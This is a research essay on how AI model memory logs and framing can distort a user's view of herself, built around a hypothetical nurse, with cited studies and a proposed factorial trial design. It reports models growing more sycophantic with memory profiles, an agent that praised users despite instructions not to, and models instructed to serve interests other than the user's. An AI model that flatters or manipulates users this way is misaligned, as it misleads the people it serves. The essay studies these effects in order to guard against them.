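Removing information from an assistant's memory can take more than one step. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring a subject up but leaves the original in place. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any other copies. In Claude, entries remain after the user deletes the conversation that produced them. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app. If the nurse deletes "tends to doubt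 herself" but keeps the March conversation, an assistant that also consults past chats could reach the same conclusion again.

### More memory, more agreement

Memory can also make an assistant more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students and condensed each student's into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

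With a memory profile, sycophantic answers rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. With the full conversations instead, they rose by 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in either case, and Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the full conversations but not with the profile.

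Bensal and colleagues found that condensed memories might do more harm than full conversations, because they can make a model more likely to give answers that fit a user's mistaken belief. They generated conversations in which a user expressed such a belief, for example a moral rule that would justify doing something wrong. They then gave models a related question with two or more possible answers, and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer the user's belief favoured. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it had the full conversation, and in 41.2% when it had notes extracted by Mem0, a commercial memory system. With two other memory systems, it switched in 34.3% and 18.1% of cases. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where the rate rose from 1.1% with the full conversation to between 2.6% and 3.7%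 with the memory systems.

The extraction step seems to be mainly responsible. It tends to keep what the user claimed and drop what the assistant said in reply. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user's mistake or argued against it, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user had accepted the correction. Replacing the extracted notes with a short summary of both sides of the conversation cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, without making the system worse at recalling facts.

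Memory can also improve answers. Notes from Mem0 led the model to correct itself on 87% of the moral questions where it was initially wrong and the user in the conversation had been right. Memory apparently makes a model more likely to follow the user's earlier view, whether or not that view is correct.

The conversations in these tests were artificial, and the user's mistake bore directly on the question that followed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested a more general kind of profile in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement, including some in which users misjudged themselves. Adding a paragraph about the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o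 Mini.

A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were apparently responding to the profile's content and not just its presence. A long technical conversation without a profile slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The users were fictional, so the 6.97 points don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

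A user profile can make an assistant more or less likely to defer to the user, depending on the assistant's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models short descriptions of fictional users. When the models advised users on personal questions, the descriptions made them more emotionally supportive but less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. When the models debated with users as equals, the descriptions made them more open to the user's position.

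This is partly reassuring for the nurse, who mostly asks for advice. But the advisers often challenged the user's framing by offering an explanation based on the user's traits. If she writes that her ward is dangerously short of staff, an assistant with the log entry "tends to doubt herself" in its prompt might replace her framing with that one and suggest that the real problem is her confidence.

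### What editing can't reach

When the nurse deletes the entry, she only changes what the software can put into future prompts. If she has spent three months reading that she doubts herself, she may still believe it, and may even tell the assistant so again.

Reading the log can also influence her. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that an AI summary that comes too early can remove the uncertainty people need to interpret their own experience. The argument is largely philosophical, but Blashki's experience fits it, since he accepted ChatGPT's portrait of his year before thinking about the year himself. The nurse could write a few lines about her month before she opens the log. She should also make any new self-rating before reading the log, just as she should before looking at her old ratings.

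She may also make the log less accurate by editing it. She might delete "tends to doubt herself" because it is unpleasant to read, but keep "stays calm in a crisis", although that also rests on a single night. After a few months, she will have turned the log into material for the good-shift version of the assistant. Someone in low spirits might instead delete the praise because it no longer seems true. There seems to be little evidence on which entries people delete, but they probably judge compliments less strictly than criticism.

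One way to avoid this is to ask the same question about every entry, such as "What happened, and how often?" If the nurse can't name at least three occasions that support an entry about her character, she could replace it with the event behind it, such as "On 12 March she checked a dose twice and worried about it afterwards." This would give the assistant less to generalise from. Under the same rule, "stays calm in a crisis" would become a description of how she handled one patient that night.

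Even when a log is perfectly fair, the retrieval step and the model's instructions affect what the assistant says. The two versions of the nurse's assistant could therefore share the same log and still bring up different shifts. The nurse could correct every entry and still hear only about her good shifts. To notice this, she would need to see which entries the assistant uses and how often, which ChatGPT's list of sources shows only in part.

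### Would she notice a changed record?

Research on choice blindness suggests that users would often miss mistakes in a record of their own opinions. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some cases the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

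The same thing can happen with written ratings. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with various moral statements. The researchers then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements, so that people's own ratings expressed the opposite view. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement.

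Symptom ratings are closer to what the nurse records. In *Misinformation increases symptom reporting*, Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011) had students rate their psychological symptoms and then explain some of their ratings, a few of which the researchers had secretly raised. Most students didn't notice the change, and when they rated the symptoms again a week later, they tended to give higher ratings than they had originally. This may be partly because students who were unsure about a symptom to begin with were more likely both to miss the change and to revise their rating.

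Explaining an altered answer may strengthen the effect. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that people's political views moved further toward the altered answers if they had given reasons for them. If the nurse wrote "coping, but tired" in January, an assistant that later asks, "You said in January that you were barely coping. What was that like?" invites her to explain an answer she didn't give. She might then produce a convincing account of a worse January than the one she had.

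The researchers in these experiments deceived people on purpose, but a memory log can change without anyone intending to mislead. ChatGPT's background process already updates entries as time passes, which is useful for travel plans. But a similar update could turn "coped with most shifts in January" into "has become better at coping", and both versions would look like ordinary notes. Participants saw the altered answers soon after giving the originals, while the nurse might not look at her log for months, so she would probably be even less likely to notice a change.

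### Designing a log that is harder to distort

A better log would let the nurse see where an entry came from and how it has changed. The entry from March might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Her own words | "I checked the dose twice and still lay awake worrying about it." |
| Date and source | 12 March, with a link to the conversation |
| The assistant's interpretation | "May doubt herself after difficult shifts", based on one remark |
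| Her reply | "That was one night. The packaging had changed." |
| Earlier version | "Tends to doubt herself", replaced on 3 April |
| Use | In the prompt for six answers since March |

The most important feature of the nurse's log is that it keeps her words separate from the assistant's. As one fix, Bensal and colleagues made Mem0 include the assistant's side of the conversation. This roughly halved sycophancy on the moral questions, but the software often recorded the assistant's correction as part of the user's own view. A mistake like that in the nurse's log would make the assistant's phrases look like hers, and she could no longer use the log to find out where a phrase came from.

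Dates and sources let the user check an interpretation against what she wrote. Dates also show which entries are outdated, and the software could drop interpretations after, say, three months unless she renews them. Zhang and colleagues propose holding new entries until the user approves, edits or rejects them, and treating the system's inferences as hypotheses until she confirms them. The results on accepted corrections suggest that storing her reply next to the interpretation could also improve the assistant's answers, provided the software retrieves the two together.

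Approval is an imperfect check because people tend to say yes when a chatbot prompts them to confirm something, as they did in the survey by Barari and colleagues. The nurse could instead describe the event in her own words before she sees the assistant's interpretation. That takes more effort, so it makes sense only for entries about her character, abilities or feelings, not for facts such as which hospital she works at.

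Keeping earlier versions protects against silent changes, but it conflicts with the right to delete. A nurse who has removed a note about her depression doesn't want it to remain under "earlier versions". The log could erase the text and keep only a dated record that she deleted an entry. She would then know that the log is incomplete, but nobody could read the deleted note.

The developer controls every version stored in its own app, so the nurse also needs a copy somewhere else. Claude's data exports include its memory. For other assistants, she can paste the entries into a document, email it to herself once a month, and compare each copy with the previous one. These copies are for checking and may not work well as backups. Anthropic describes importing memories as experimental, because Claude extracts the key information again and may leave out personal details unrelated to work. Her baseline,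 goals and unassisted ratings should stay out of the log, since the assistant could read them there.

### Protection and friction

An editable log mainly limits the effect of framing on which facts come to mind. If the nurse removes a slanted entry early, the assistant is less likely to keep repeating it. Her own dated words can also correct a false memory of January if she reads the original wording. The log helps little once her standards have changed, and it doesn't stop her from giving a polite answer when the assistant asks how she is. No experiment seems to have tested whether reading or editing a log narrows the framing gap.

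Much of the assistant's influence can remain even when users can read and edit the log. The assistant chooses which entries to mention and in what tone, and it may draw on past chats or connected apps that the log doesn't show. The nurse's own preference for flattering entries can add to the problem.

More people can alter a memory log than can alter a sheet of paper in a drawer. The nurse can rewrite the log, and so can the assistant's software, with or without telling her. If she uses Claude through her employer, the account owner can delete every user's saved memories by turning the memory feature off. Anyone who can unlock her phone may be able to read or edit the entries, which is a risk for someone with a controlling partner.

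Users in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 entries each on average, which a person could read in ten minutes. Checking each entry against its source would take longer, and many users will never open the page. Deleting entries also makes the assistant less helpful, because it has less information about the user. If the nurse removes everything about her low periods, the assistant can't recognise the start of another one.

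The nurse can avoid some unwanted entries by asking about a problem without saying it is hers. Dash and colleagues give the example of replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a general question about strategies for quitting. In their tests, more than 94% of questions reworded this way no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. The nurse could ask what helps people who lie awake after a shift, and she would probably get useful advice. But it would be advice for nurses in general, and after a bad night she may want a response meant for her.

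## How to test whether the safeguards work

No published trial seems to have tested any of the six safeguards against an assistant's framing over weeks or months. The evidence for them comes from separate studies of topics such as memory, goal-setting and surveys. Only a direct trial could show how well they protect people who talk to the same assistant for half a year.

The nearest precedent is a trial analysed in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026). Young adults were randomly assigned to spend four days thinking about their careers either in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions on a fixed form. They also rated themselves every day for four days beforehand. In the larger of the trial's two rounds, which 224 people completed, those who had talked with the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly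 more doubtful than those who had used the form.

So a conversation can leave people with a different view of their own plans than a form does. But the trial can't show whether an anchor protects anyone from framing, because it didn't compare two selections of true facts and both groups recorded the same baseline.

### Two framings, with and without an anchor

A trial of one safeguard needs four groups. Suppose the safeguard is having nurses reread a baseline from January. Researchers toss a coin twice for each nurse who joins. The first toss determines whether her assistant brings up mostly good shifts or mostly hard ones. The second determines whether she rereads her January baseline just before she rates her coping in June. This is called a factorial design because it includes every combination of the two factors.

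With the same invented averages as in the earlier example of rereading, the result would look like this:

| | Good-shift version | Hard-shift version | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Rereads her January page | 6.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 |

The anchor's effect is the difference between the two gaps, 0.5 points. The average ratings of nurses with and without the anchor are 5.95 and 6.0, so comparing only those averages would miss almost all of the effect.

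All four groups should rate themselves on a form that the assistant has no access to. The nurses without the anchor should read something as long as the anchor, such as a description they wrote in January of their journey to work. Otherwise the nurses with the anchor would differ from the others in how long they paused before answering, as well as in what they read.

The two versions of the assistant should differ only in which shifts they bring up. Both could use the same model, instructions and memory log, while the retrieval software passes on mostly good shifts in one version and mostly hard ones in the other. Other small differences can affect the results. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people using the assistant with memory were less inclined to take its advice after the first session than people using the plain version, although the assistant had nothing to remember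 yet. The researchers suspect this happened because only the memory version had instructions about personalising.

Users can also undo a framing, for example by asking the assistant to stop mentioning bad nights. Kirk and colleagues simulated users asking models to change their manner mid-conversation. Models whose manner was set by written instructions changed a great deal, while those under a steering vector hardly changed. Choosing the shifts before the model sees them would probably withstand such requests better than an instruction to "be encouraging".

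### Did people get the framing they were meant to get?

Researchers would need to read the conversations to learn whether the safeguards work. Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns from the career trial, using language models that they had first checked against two human coders. The agent mostly followed rules that are easy to check, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, which it kept 72% of the time, but it ignored rules about manner. Its instructions in the larger round included not validating everything people said and asking gently challenging questions, but it praised or approved in 52% of its turns and challenged people in 1.2%.

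If the hard-shift version were nearly as cheerful as the good-shift one, the framing gap would be small and every safeguard would look unnecessary. Researchers can check whether the rule "mention mostly hard shifts" is being followed by counting. They could decide in advance that at least three-quarters of the shifts each version mentions must be of the intended kind, and count a sample every week.

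### Changed reports or changed lives

A framing gap can include a real benefit, so the trial also needs an outcome that doesn't depend on participants' opinions of themselves. For nurses, researchers could collect hospital sick-day records and sleep-tracker data from all four groups.

If the ratings differ by 0.8 points but sleep and sick days are the same with both versions, the framing has probably changed what nurses report more than how they live, though neither record measures dread or pride. If nurses with the good-shift version also sleep forty minutes longer, some of the gap reflects a real difference in their lives.

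The records also help catch a useless anchor, such as one that leads everyone to rate themselves 5. A good anchor should narrow the gap while ratings follow the records at least as closely as before.

### When recording a baseline changes people

If only the anchor group writes a page in January and rereads it in June, the trial can't separate the effect of rereading from the effect of writing. A nurse who writes that she sits in the car for ten minutes before going in might start getting more sleep, or become sceptical when the assistant later calls her resilient, even if she never rereads the page.

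The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to detect this in 1949. In a Solomon four-group design, half the participants skip the first measurement. Applied to framing, with nobody rereading anything, the groups would be:

1. January baseline, good-shift version
2. January baseline, hard-shift version
3. No baseline, good-shift version
4. No baseline, hard-shift version

If the gap between the first two groups is 0.6 points and the gap between the last two is 0.8, recording a baseline has by itself narrowed the gap by 0.2. If the first two groups average higher than the last two, recording has raised ratings whichever version people used.

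Under this design, researchers can't adjust for where groups 3 and 4 started, which makes the estimates less precise. A responsible trial also has to screen people for depression before it begins, so even those groups will have answered some questions about themselves. Akbulut and colleagues presented their intake survey as an eligibility check, which may at least keep people from connecting it with what comes later.

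The alternative is to record everyone's baseline but show it only to the anchor group in June. This gives every participant a starting point and isolates the effect of rereading it. But if writing the baseline already protects people, the gap will be smaller in all the groups, and the trial will underestimate how much the whole safeguard helps someone who would otherwise have written nothing.

The second design seems better for the main trial, with about 400 extra people who record no baseline, split evenly between the two versions. That is enough people to detect whether recording a baseline noticeably shifts the average rating, but not whether it narrows the gap.

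### How many people it takes

Researchers first need to know that there is a gap. The number of people required in each of two groups is roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (gap)²

The gap is measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. A gap of 0.20 is a reasonable guess, because that was the difference in social satisfaction after three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Detecting it requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.20², or 392 people per group.

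Showing that an anchor halves this gap is much harder:

people per cell = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (change in the gap)²

The change is now 0.10, so each of the four groups needs 4 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01, or 3,136 people. The total is 12,544, 16 times the 784 needed to detect the gap. It is that much larger because halving the effect size quadruples the number per group, comparing four averages instead of two doubles it again, and there are twice as many groups.

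Measuring a baseline reduces the required sample size, because much of the variation in June ratings comes from people having started at different levels. If baseline and June ratings correlate at r, adjusting for the baseline multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, that factor is 0.51, which reduces 3,136 to about 1,600.

| What the trial should detect | People per group | In all | In all, with a baseline correlating 0.7 |
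|---|---|---|---|
| A gap of 0.20 | 392 | 784 | 400 |
| An anchor that removes a gap of 0.20 | 784 | 3,136 | 1,600 |
| An anchor that halves a gap of 0.20 | 3,136 | 12,544 | 6,400 |
| An anchor that halves a gap of 0.40 | 784 | 3,136 | 1,600 |

The correlation between baseline and June ratings could easily be lower over six months. If it were 0.5, detecting a halving of a 0.20 gap would take 2,352 people per cell. But researchers could average four weekly ratings in June instead of relying on one. If those ratings correlate at 0.8 with each other and 0.7 with the baseline, 1,130 people per cell would be enough.

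It makes sense to run the small trial first, because if several hundred nurses show no gap after a few months, there is little point in recruiting thousands to see what narrows it. But an average can hide large effects on a few people. *Measuring Models’ Manipulation* describes a study by Jocelyn Shen and colleagues in which people rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after one conversation with GPT-4o. When the model was instructed to serve interests other than the user's, the median shift was only 3.3 points, but the standard deviation was about 22. Researchers should therefore compare the spread of the nurses' ratings as well as the averages.

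A cheaper design randomises the same person many times. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) randomly assigned students a type of review activity after each practice session, a median of seven times per student over five weeks. The nurse's assistant could similarly choose at random each week whether to remind her of good or hard shifts. Each nurse would serve as her own comparison, so the trial would need far fewer nurses. But this design measures how one week's reminders affect the next week's rating, while the worry is about effects that build up over months. Students in the 2026 trial also rated the usefulness of only 91 of their 171 practice sessions, so even five weeks of repeated questions can leave many blanks.

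### What other multi-week trials offer

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have shown that a factorial trial with an ordinary assistant is feasible. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). Participants filled in a survey before starting and another every week.

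Two of the study's design choices are worth avoiding. It had no group without AI, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused the slight average drop in loneliness. They also first measured emotional dependence on the chatbot after a week of use, when use could already have affected it.

Participants averaged only about five minutes a day. A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which also analysed over three million conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. A trial of framing should recruit people who already talk to an assistant about their lives, since a sample of light users could miss the people framing affects most.

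*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 people either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day for three weeks. The researchers waited until the end to ask for permission to read the chats, so that people would talk naturally. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had improved their relationships, but they didn't score differently on a separate questionnaire about their social health. This is a good reason not to use answers to "Has the assistant helped you?" as the main outcome.

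*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared 89 people who used an assigned assistant for personal matters for five weeks with 60 who carried on as usual. Adding a group of nurses who carry on as usual would show whether both framings move nurses in the same direction, which we can't learn by comparing the two framings only with each other.

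### Drop-out, blinding and length

| Study | Length | Lost before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 10% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | 15% |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 3 weeks | 16% with AI, 10% without |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 9% |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 61%, including exclusions |
| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | 25% |
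| *Living with AI Companions* | About a year, two surveys | 63% |

Pay probably explains some of the differences in dropout. Chandra and colleagues paid for each part separately, so that nobody lost money by leaving, and they think this made leaving more common. If 30% of nurses left over six months, a trial that needed 1,600 people per cell at the end would have to start with about 2,290 in each.

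Uneven dropout is a bigger problem than high dropout. If the nurses most discouraged by the hard-shift version quit first, the gap will shrink just as it does when they skip ratings. A tedious anchor can also cause uneven dropout, as the 20-minute questionnaire may have done for Schimpf and colleagues. Researchers should keep asking for ratings from nurses who stop using the assistant, and analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, as *AI for Proactive Mental Health* did. Fang and colleagues instead excluded people who missed three days in a row, which is risky when the assigned version may have caused the absences.

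A nurse will know whether she has reread her January page, but she doesn't need to know which version of the assistant she has or what the researchers expect. Colleagues who rate her shouldn't know either. At the end, researchers should ask all participants to guess their version. If most guess correctly, some of the gap could come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

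Collecting ratings every month for six months would show whether the gap grows, levels off or fades. The developer would have to keep the same model running the whole time, because an update during the study could change both versions.

### One safeguard or all six

Researchers could switch each of the six safeguards on or off independently. With two framings, that gives 128 combinations, with only 50 people in each if 6,400 take part. Half of all participants would have any given safeguard, so the estimate for each one would still use data from everyone. But this works only if the safeguards don't affect each other much, and few nurses would keep up with five or six of them.

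Testing each safeguard alone, all six together, and none at all avoids that assumption but requires 16 cells of 1,600 people, or 25,600 in total. A more realistic plan is to first compare the full set with no safeguards. If the full set barely narrows the gap, no single safeguard is likely to do much, unless people gave up because there was too much to do. If the full set works, researchers can remove one safeguard at a time.

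The second coin toss must work differently for some safeguards. To test unassisted ratings, it should decide whether the nurse answers in the chat or on a separate form. Researchers should handle sleep records and colleagues' opinions like the baseline, collecting them for everyone and showing them to half. Every nurse should keep the right to delete what an assistant has stored about her, so to test the memory log, researchers could ask only half the nurses to review their log each month.

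### The ethics of assigning framings

This trial will randomly assign some nurses to hear about their worst nights for six months. Whether researchers may do this on purpose is an open question, even though companies already make similar choices for millions of users without a trial. A milder contrast, in which each version mentions both kinds of shift in a ratio of two to one, would ease the concern. But it would also produce a smaller gap between the groups, and halving the gap quadruples the number of people who must be exposed to detect it.

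Researchers should state in the consent form that the assistant chooses which shifts to mention and that those shifts aren't a fair sample. This is honest and keeps the two versions equally accurate, so the warning is worth including even though it may weaken both framings. People who are severely depressed or about to decide whether to leave their job shouldn't take part.

Other trials have developed useful protections. Akbulut and colleagues ran a two-day pilot with 119 people and noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems.

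Stopping rules should be in writing before the first conversation. If a participant's score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire rises by five points, or they mention suicide at all, a clinician could call them and they could be switched to a balanced version. For the whole trial, an independent committee could compare the two versions every month and stop if depression scores or sick days were clearly worse with one of them. The committee should use a stricter significance threshold than 5%, because repeated checks produce more false alarms. A difference in coping ratings alone shouldn't stop the trial, since the trial is meant to measure that difference.

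After the study, Akbulut and colleagues told all participants, including those who had left early, which version they had used, and let them have their data removed. The nurse should also get a list of all the shifts she described, with a mark beside those the assistant brought up. Researchers should tell her promptly, rather than wait for a later follow-up to measure how long the framing lasts, because she may be using her view of the past six months to plan her career. If she faces an unexpected decision about her job in April, she should be able to find out then which version she used.

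### What would count against each safeguard

| Safeguard | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nurses who reread their January page show as wide a gap as those who read about their journey to work |
| Early goals and commitments | Nurses with the good-shift version say they have met their January goals more often, although the calendar counts are the same |
| Unassisted rating | The gap is as wide on the separate form as in the chat |
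| Behavioural and performance measures | Nurses who see their own records before rating themselves show as wide a gap as those who don't |
| Other people's judgments | Colleagues and partners also rate users of the good-shift version higher, although sleep and sick days don't differ |
| Editable memory log | Nurses who review their log every month show as wide a gap as those who don't |

If there is no gap even without an anchor, the trial is not evidence that the safeguards fail, but it weakens the case for using them.

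A trial that finds no benefit may have missed a real one. Suppose the gap is 0.20 standard deviations both with and without the anchor, in a trial large enough to detect a halving of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the change would run from −0.07 to +0.07, so the anchor could be removing up to 35% of the gap. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a benefit would justify half an hour of a nurse's time, and call the safeguard a failure only if the interval excludes one that large.
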